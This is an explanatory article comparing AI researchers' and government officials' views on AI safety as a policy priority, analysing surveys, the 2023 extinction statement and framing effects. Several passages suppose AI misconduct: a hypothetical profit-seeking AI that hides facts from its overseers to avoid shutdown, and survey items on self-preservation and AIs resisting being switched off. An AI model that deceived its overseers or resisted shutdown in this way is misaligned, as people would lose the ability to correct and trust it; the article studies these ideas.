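# How AI researchers and government officials differ on AI safety as a policy priority

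## Who is being compared, and what counts as a priority

AI safety is work and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems through misuse, accidents or loss of control (when AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it). The worst harms under discussion are catastrophic, meaning mass death or comparable damage, or existential, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives have publicly called for treating these dangers as a global priority. Governments have responded unevenly, and officials disagree with the researchers and with one another about how much government time, money and legislation AI safety deserves.

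An official may rank AI safety low because they think the researchers are wrong. But an official can also accept the researchers' estimate in full and still put AI safety last on a list of ten priorities. The two look the same in a newspaper's summary of a poll, and telling them apart requires knowing whom each person works for and which question they answered. Nobody has yet put the same questions to researchers, civil servants and politicians, so any comparison has to rely on studies that asked different people different questions.

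### The groups

Academic AI researchers publish and teach at universities. They answer mainly to their peers, who review their papers and grant applications, and tenure lets senior researchers say unwelcome things with little risk to their jobs. Most academic AI researchers do not work on safety. Staff of AI companies build and sell the systems and answer to managers and, through them, to investors. Many also own part of the company, so those who warn about AI have both inside knowledge and a financial interest. Safety specialists study how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. They are spread across universities, companies, donor-funded non-profits and a few government institutes rather than forming a separate profession. Many presumably chose the subject because they were already worried about it, which matters when someone reports their answers as "expert opinion".

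On the government side, civil servants are permanent, unelected employees who draft options and run programmes for whichever party holds office. They can raise an issue with decision-makers but cannot make it the top priority themselves. Political appointees arrive with a president or minister, usually leave with them, and answer to whoever chose them. In Washington they run whole departments, while special advisers, the nearest British equivalent, have much less formal power. Legislators make laws and answer to voters and, in practice, to party leaders. Heads of government are responsible for all policy areas, so they must weigh AI against wars, hospitals and food prices.

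Britain and the United States, which supply most of the evidence, also arrange these jobs differently. British ministers normally sit in Parliament, and a prime minister can lose office between elections if the governing party withdraws its support. A US president serves a fixed term, and members of Congress cannot hold executive office. National security practitioners don't fit into any one of these categories, since the term includes soldiers, civil servants, appointees and contractors.

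### Likelihood, rank, rules and action

People conflate four things when they say that someone "takes AI risk seriously": the probability the person assigns to a harm, where the harm ranks among their other worries, whether they support a binding rule against it, and whether they spend working hours, budget or political capital on it.

Expected harm, worry and support for regulation can differ when researchers measure them separately. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would probably be and which three risks worried them most. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity and eighth by worry. Some of that gap may reflect who answered, since experts rated severity only in the areas they knew but chose their top three from the whole list. Among politicians, Hatz, Dreksler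 and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found that Democrats and Republicans in local office had broadly similar expectations of what AI would do but differed more over what government should do about it. Most of these officials also thought their own local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so even strong supporters of regulation might have had no occasion to act.

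People who agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is can still rank it differently as a priority. In an invented example, a researcher and a minister both estimate a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years, meaning an event that kills at least a million people. That works out to at least 20,000 expected deaths, or 2,000 a year. The researcher ranks AI catastrophe first because she considers it far more serious than the other problems she could work on, such as biased hiring software or unreliable benchmarks.

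The minister is considering a hospital reform that would save about 500 lives a year, a figure his officials are fairly sure of. They estimate that a national AI law would cut the risk by only a twentieth, because the country hosts none of the leading AI developers. A twentieth of 20,000 is 1,000 lives over the decade, or 100 a year. The hospital reform would save five times as many, so the minister can put it first without doubting the 2%.

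The researcher can reasonably reply that a million deaths is the minimum. Suppose a tenth of that 2% is extinction. A 0.2% chance of losing eight billion people is 16 million expected deaths, and a twentieth of that is 800,000, or 80,000 a year, far more than the hospital figure. The minister can answer that he does not trust a calculation that multiplies a small, unmeasurable probability by everyone alive, or that nobody elected him to govern by it. They still agree on the original 2%, but disagree about how much weight the worst outcomes should carry and how much one country can do.

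In October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told listeners not to lose sleep over it (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He argued that leaders should act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious and because the developers themselves were giving the warning. He held back from binding rules, saying "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", on the ground that nobody can write sensible law for something they do not yet fully understand. But he pointed to £100 million already committed to a taskforce, announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and was about to host an international summit on the subject. A pollster who asked him only about regulation would have counted him as a sceptic, despite the money and time he gave the subject. His spending is also hard to interpret,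 because the same speech promised almost a billion pounds for a supercomputer.

### The statement of May 2023

The usual reference point is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories want reducing the danger of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside" other threats to whole societies, with pandemics and nuclear war as the examples. More than 375 people had signed it by the day of release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coalition of AI leaders sees ‘societal-scale risks’ from the technology’s misuse* (2023).

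The signatories of the 2023 AI extinction statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, as did a former president of Estonia and a serving US congressman, Ted Lieu. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledges that leaders from Meta had not signed. The organisers sorted the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", but the groups are hard to separate in practice. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, are listed as scientists, while Sam Altman, who also runs one, is listed among the others.

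Many people could sign the May sentence because it commits them to so little. It gives no probability, proposes no rule and assigns no task to anyone in particular. A letter that Elon Musk and others had signed two months earlier was more specific, seeking a pause in AI development, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) recalled. The May sentence only ranks the risk, and does so loosely, since "alongside" could mean equal to pandemics and nuclear war or merely in the same category. The Center for AI Safety said the sentence was meant to open up discussion and let people see how many others shared the concern, and vague wording helps with that.

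Readers quickly added meanings that the statement does not contain. The headline of the organisers' own press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that the statement does not make. SiliconANGLE read the statement as a warning about misuse, a word that does not appear in it. The comparison with pandemics is also ambiguous, because a danger can belong in the same class as pandemics and still get very little attention. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, remarked in the release that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19.

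Officials still adopted the wording. In September 2023, European Commission president von der Leyen (2023) quoted the whole sentence to the European Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address*, and Sunak also quoted it in full six weeks later. Pollsters have used it as a survey question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put it to an audience at Harvard and compared the result with two earlier uses. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed with the sentence. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 93% of Kestin and Soares's audience before the event began. "Global priority" has thus become close to a standard survey measure, though respondents may differ in what they think they are agreeing to.

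### Two meanings of "AI safety"

The word "safety" causes a similar problem. Broadly defined, AI safety covers any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, such as a hiring tool marking down women, a chatbot leaking medical records, or a model helping someone make a pathogen. Narrowly defined, it covers only catastrophes, mostly from systems more capable than today's. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call these the Safety Conception and the Catastrophic Conception. They think many safety researchers would accept the broad definition if shown it, yet often speak and organise as though the narrow one were correct. They favour the broad definition, partly because the choice affects whose advice governments hear. If privacy research does not count as safety research, ministers are less likely to consult privacy researchers about safety.

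Other writers define AI safety differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an adversary, so a terrorist's use of a chatbot would be a security matter. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a separate term, "existential safety", for the gravest cases. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, acknowledges that the definition varies with the community using it.

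Officials and researchers can disagree about whether AI safety has been made a priority because they use the term differently. A legislator who has passed a law against election deepfakes might say that she has made AI safety a priority, while a researcher who uses the term to mean preventing loss of control might say that she has done nothing about it. The two might still agree on how likely a deepfake is to swing an election and how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

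Agreement can mislead in the same way. Hatz and colleagues found that 72% of local officials favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". An official worried about extinction could support that, as could one worried only about discrimination. Sunak quoted a sentence about extinction and then gave his new institute a remit that began with bias and misinformation.

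### Who answers, and how the question runs

Self-selection distorts results when the people who choose to answer a survey or take a meeting differ from those who do not. The Harvard survey polled an audience that had come in March to hear Nate Soares, who wrote the survey with Kestin, present his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before he spoke, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was about 50%. A 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a very similar question found a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares say self-selection probably explains part of the difference. The problem is greater for the 2023 statement, because a list of signatures does not show how many people saw the text and declined.

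The response rate is the share of those invited who reply. If 600 legislators receive a questionnaire, 60 return it, and 30 of those call AI safety a priority, the reported figure would be 50%. The true figure could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the other 540 agree, to 95%, if all of them do. The 50% might still be right, since the 60 who replied might resemble the rest, but the reader has to assume that they do. At Harvard, about 180 people attended and 89 completed both questionnaires, so the main results leave out about half of an audience that was already self-selected.

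Framing is the effect of a question's wording and format on the answers. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, an instruction the 2023 survey did not include. They also had respondents choose from ranges, while the earlier researchers had them write in a number. Either change could have moved the median, and nobody knows how much of the gap comes from these changes rather than from differences in who responded.

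Format matters at least as much for questions about priority. Respondents can agree that something "should be a global priority" without ranking anything else lower. Saeri and colleagues made their experts choose three risks out of 24, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew 26.8%. That is a strong result, since an even spread would have given each risk 12.5%, but it looks weak beside the 70% of US voters who endorsed the extinction sentence. Politicians face something much closer to the forced choice, because a legislature has limited time.

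Most of the evidence on what officials think comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, so findings about "policymakers" may not apply to officials in the European Union, let alone China.

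## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Two of the largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other on existential risk because they asked different questions. The first, from 2023, asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The median estimate was 5% on most versions of the question, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave 10% or more. The second, from 2024, asked what worried researchers most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. Campaigners and sceptics can therefore both quote accurate figures to ministers in support of opposing views.

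### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and paid participants. About 15% of those contacted (2,778 people) responded between 5 and 24 October. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the peer-reviewed results, which are now three years old.

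Nearly everyone who took the survey gave a view on extinction twice. First, each person received one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the period:

- The first question gave the cause as "future AI advances".
- The second gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", in other words loss of control.
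- The third repeated the first and added "within the next 100 years".

All respondents received the other question, in which they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

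| What respondents estimated (2023) | Number answering | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar from AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last column as "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. "At least" must be correct for the control question, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10%, which it is not.

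The question about losing control of AI drew a higher median than the general question about AI destroying humanity. This is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI might destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The gap is also smaller than it looks. People answer in round numbers, and 47% already gave 10% or more on the general question, so only a few more such answers would have moved its median from 5% to 10%. The mean on that question was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note. It is far above the median because a minority gave very high figures.

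Grace and colleagues found that 68% of these researchers still thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents expected an even chance of such machines moved from 2060 to 2047, but the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives figures for a December 2024 survey, presumably this one, though it does not name the survey. A quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania does not quote the question, so the apparent doubling of the median since 2023 could come from different wording. It could also come from a small shift in answers, which can be enough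 to move a median from one round number to another. Hanania was struck by the spread of answers and took it as a sign that the field has no consensus for an outsider to trust.

Other surveys that asked for likelihoods got lower or less comparable numbers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and got responses from 524 of the 2,652 they contacted. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence at 2% and the chance of an extremely good one at 20%. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a forecasting study the same year, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among "superforecasters",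 people with a record of accurate predictions.

Saeri and colleagues asked about a much lower threshold, counting either more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths as catastrophic. Assuming business as usual, their experts gave 18 of the 24 listed risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. An expert could give a 10% chance because of a very expensive cyberattack that killed no one.

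### Asking for one worry

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team, at University College London (UCL), collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed a random sample of 99,516, kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses.

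The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. Their answers were sorted by hand into 51 categories, with some placed in two or three. The largest category was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control, accounted for 4.0%, and existential risk for 3.4%, or roughly 126 people.

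Few researchers named existential risk, but no category had a large share of the answers. With 51 categories and one category per answer, an even spread would give each about 2%. The share for existential risk also depends on how the team defined the categories. The team put the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety" (1.6%), and it had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk and alignment gives 12% at most, and less if some answers fell into several categories. By comparison, O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the categories are combined, more researchers worried about how people will use AI than about what it will do by itself.

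A researcher whose greatest fear is criminals with better tools has put AI safety first under the broad definition of the term, though most such answers would not count under the catastrophes-only definition. One respondent in the malicious-use category reported no worry about a rogue superintelligence and named criminals, armies and profit-seeking companies instead.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. Some 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

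### How both results can be true

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers who answer both surveys, 30 put the probability of AI ending humanity or permanently crippling it at 1%, 23 at 5%, and 47 at 10% or more, so the median is 5%. When each then writes down one worry, three write existential risk, four write alignment and control, and 11 write malicious use. Even if everyone who wrote existential risk or alignment and control is among the 47, 40 researchers still gave that outcome at least a one-in-ten chance and wrote down a different worry.

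One of those 40 might put the chance of extinction at 10%, with most of that risk after her lifetime, but be nearly certain that criminals will use AI for fraud this year, and so answer "fraud". Another might name hiring software because he works on it and could help fix it. The question was about what worried them most, and people can answer that without multiplying the probability of each harm by the number of deaths it would cause.

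Suppose that 87 of the 100 say the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, nine say the risks are greater and four don't know. Only 13 people are outside the 87, so at least 34 of the 47 who give disaster a 10% chance or more also think the benefits at least balance the risks. Real respondents have given similar combinations of answers. In AI Impacts' survey, 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

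Readers who multiply the risk by the number of deaths will object that no improvement in medicine or office work makes up for a 10% risk of extinction, so these people must be confused or not really mean their 10%. Some probably don't mean it. Others may have been thinking of today's chatbots when they weighed benefits against risks, and of a far-off machine when they estimated the risk of extinction. The invented group shows that the two results are compatible, but not what the real respondents were thinking. The real surveys also reached different samples, eight months apart.

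The AI Impacts data offer better evidence that the two surveys can be reconciled, because the AI Impacts and UCL samples look fairly alike when asked similar questions. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh in the paper's ranking by strength of concern. UCL respondents who picked harms from a ready-made list also put disinformation in their top three, along with cybercrime and the use of data without consent.

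In a small online poll from 1 to 9 October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews asked 103 authors of AI papers both kinds of question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, gives the results. Asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse, 28.2% structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Yet 63.7% thought it very or somewhat plausible that an AI system capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so at least some of them must have chosen misuse or structural effects as the greatest risk.

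Playtech does not say how Cybernews found its 103 respondents, and even a random sample of that size could be off by about ten percentage points. The 20.4% for misalignment is also not evidence of a fivefold rise from UCL's 4.0%, because choosing from a few broad options is much easier than thinking of a worry unprompted.

Still, the poll is a reason to distrust the title of a popular article by Karanam, a member of the UCL team, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. A question about researchers' greatest worry can't support that conclusion, because someone who names a different worry may also be concerned about existential threat.

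### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Some researchers objected to being asked for probabilities at all. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts treated its respondents as though they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a number hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room to describe the risk differently. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part and criticised the framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article also says that headlines in January 2024 presented the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

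Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that governments already rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide to rush a technology or regulate it. She argues that the answers disprove the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, but she does not claim that the estimates are reliable forecasts. Her argument is much more modest than the headlines were, and the survey supports it far better than it supports the 5% figure.

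Other critics ask whether worried people were more likely to reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary from AI Impacts, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that if researchers concerned about risk were three times as likely to answer, the true share giving 10% or more would be about 20% instead of 40%. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried. If 30% of them reply and 10% of the rest do, the survey gets 60 worried answers and 80 others, so 43% of respondents are worried. Christiano thought a threefold difference was implausibly large because the invitation presented the survey as being about progress in AI.

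Grace makes the same argument about the invitation and adds some checks. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median was still 5%. This last check is the most persuasive, since someone who has barely considered AI risk is unlikely to have taken a survey to publicise it.

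People who declined for other reasons could still bias the results. Grace reports that in 2024 two of the 12 non-respondents who gave a reason said they wanted to avoid the consequences they expected from such research, such as attention shifting from present risks to long-term ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a bias in the other direction, since surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

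The numbers may also be unreliable. In an earlier study, members of the public gave estimates of AI extinction risk almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000). Grace doubts that her respondents made the same mistake, because someone who means one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%, and because people who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers.

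But her own survey contains a large framing effect. Respondents gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of machines being able to do every job by 2116. Those are nearly the same event, but the answers are 69 years apart. If wording can shift a date that much, it is hard to put much weight on the difference between 5% and, say, 2%.

Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction. The question combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. A researcher imagining a permanent AI-backed dictatorship could reasonably have answered 20% while thinking extinction almost impossible.

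### Limits of the UCL survey

UCL's response rate was lower. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. The 5,318 who finished were 5.3% of those invited, and the 4,260 whose responses were analyzed were 4.3%. Grace uses the 4.3% figure when comparing the survey with her own, and criticizes the team for leaving out a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only complete responses from people who had ticked a consent box. They assume some self-selection, but its direction is unknown. UCL offered no payment, so interest in the subject may have had more influence on who responded.

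The survey was in English only and drew its sample from papers in English. Researchers working in China made up 8% of those who gave a country, compared with 25% for the United States and 11% for the United Kingdom. The sample was also broader than AI Impacts', including social scientists who study AI and people from other sciences who use it as a tool. A quarter of respondents did not describe their job as mostly about AI. That is a reasonable way to define the field, but some of the difference between the two surveys may come from whom each counted as an AI researcher.

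The result is hard to use for policy because respondents could give only one answer. The 3.4% leaves out researchers who would have put existential risk second, just as it leaves out those who think it is nonsense. Answers also varied with beliefs about AGI. About half of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5% of them worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who disagreed and 2% of those who agreed.

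The answers date from the summer of 2024, more than two years and several generations of models ago. It is unclear how much their age matters. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, despite the developments in between. But people's greatest worry probably changes faster than their considered probability estimates, because it follows the news, which in 2024 was full of deepfakes and elections.

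The UCL team argues in its paper that the science of AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate ones, and calls the 3% figure a "corrective". It urges policymakers to deal with harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. That advice may be right, but it doesn't follow from the survey, since a small chance of a very large harm can deserve money even when few people call it their greatest worry. The team published the full list of categories with an example answer for each, so readers who distrust its interpretation can regroup the numbers. AI Impacts isn't neutral either. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two funders concerned with existential risk, paid for its survey, though Grace says that money for such work was easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone.

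### Regulation, pace and the public

Researchers have said more about research and responsibility than about particular safety laws. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined this research broadly, as any research mainly intended to reduce risks from AI. It also described the worry that an advanced AI system will do exactly what its makers ask for and not what they want. Of those surveyed, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

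The UCL answers bear more directly on regulation, but mostly concern present-day harms. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects of those systems. More than 65% thought that training models on publicly available text and images should require the creator's permission or allow creators to opt out. Academics and industry researchers hardly differed on this. Almost all respondents thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people. Regulation was the greatest worry of 4.0%, but that category combines people who feared too little regulation with people who feared too much or the wrong kind, so it can't be used to measure support for regulation.

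Researchers were split in 2023 on how fast AI should progress, and opinion may have shifted since. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. In the UCL survey a year later, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of frontier models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% preferred the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a majority for slowing or stopping, which is probably the sum of the first two figures. The three surveys do not reliably show growing support for slowing down, because the questions differ, the last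 sample is tiny, and someone who rejects "as quickly as possible" may be content with the present speed.

Researchers are much more hopeful than the public about AI's benefits, but the two groups' views on its harms are closer. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, three times the share among researchers. In the same comparison, 36% of the public saw no positive effect on people's lives, against fewer than 1% of researchers, but both groups named the same top three harms. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by the US-based Pew Research Center, in which 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the public but also wanted more regulation. In another study they cite, 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared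 with 21.2% of the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, and that about eight in ten think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, so the poll doesn't show which issue they would want legislators to address first.

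## Why some AI experts doubt the catastrophic scenarios

The AI Impacts and UCL surveys show how widely researchers' views vary but reveal little about why. At the extremes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts it at effectively zero. Field (2025) cites both estimates in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field tries to explain such gaps by asking 111 AI experts which arguments they accept and how much of the safety literature they know.

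### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work. Academics made up 66.3% of respondents, industry staff 16.3% and safety researchers 9.3%. These percentages fit a total of 86 respondents better than 111. That total would include eight safety researchers, though the safety researchers' average scores fit a group of seven. The survey's findings about safety researchers therefore come from seven or eight people, most of them from one programme.

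Respondents first rated their knowledge of eight technical terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. They then scored nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short text and scored the statements again. The table shows the first-round scores for eight of the nine statements.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
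|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
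| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The 77% agreement is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because people can accept the statement without being very worried. If the same people answered every question, at least 20% of them agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated. These views are compatible because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve some attention. Field also defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. This high bar may have led more people to call AGI too far away to worry about.

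Field sees two outlooks in the answers. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge and want researchers to be concerned. Outlooks also varied with whether respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AI off, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it.

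The evidence for two distinct camps is weak. Field mapped the outlooks by linking answers that had a correlation of at least 0.25, and at that threshold one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. These links show that certain beliefs tend to go together, but most people could still hold a mixture. The average answer on whether future AIs will be tools without goals was 3.06, almost exactly neutral. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.07, compared with the 2 that an even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would have produced, so many respondents must have been somewhere in the middle.

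### Does study produce concern?

One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that capable AI systems will tend to pursue similar intermediate goals whatever their final goal, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge and tells it to maximise profit. The system works out that it can't make a profit if people shut it down, so it sends its overseers a memo that leaves out anything they might object to, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

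Only 21% of Field's respondents knew this concept well or fairly well. His abstract wrongly describes them as the only ones who had "heard of" it, when 37% knew at least a little about it. For scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 23% knew the concept at least fairly well, compared with 47% for the alignment problem in general. Some respondents also had gaps in mainstream machine learning, as 43% had never heard of, or had only heard of, empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of how machines learn.

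Respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected AI to remain a tool without goals, compared with 41% of those who weren't. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

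But people who already worry about AI risk are also more likely to read about it. Theologians presumably believe in God more often than other people do, largely because believers are more likely to take up theology. Epidemiologists presumably worry more about pandemics than other people do, and studying pandemics probably causes some of that worry. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which pattern AI safety follows.

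Some of the link comes from including AI safety researchers. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, and about four of them thought people could always turn AI off. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average score was 1.29. If all seven were among the 25, removing them leaves about four of 18 who agreed, or 22%. That is still well below 41%, but a comparison that depends on four people is weak evidence.

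Field's reading exercise was a better test because he assigned the texts at random. Some respondents read the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, and others read an older essay by Bill Joy on technological dangers or a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. A comparison group read a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so average scores after reading would have to differ by about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale to stand out. Less than five minutes of reading is unlikely to change scores that much, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from longer study.

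### What Gates's interviewees accepted and rejected

Vael Gates gathered some earlier evidence through longer conversations, interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Field later used 42 of the transcripts to write his nine statements, so the two studies are not fully independent.

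Gates put two arguments to the researchers. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that AI systems will avoid being shut down because staying on helps them achieve their goals, an example of instrumental convergence. Each argument was called valid by 55 of the 97 researchers at some point in the conversation. Many wavered, and more than half also called each argument invalid at some point.

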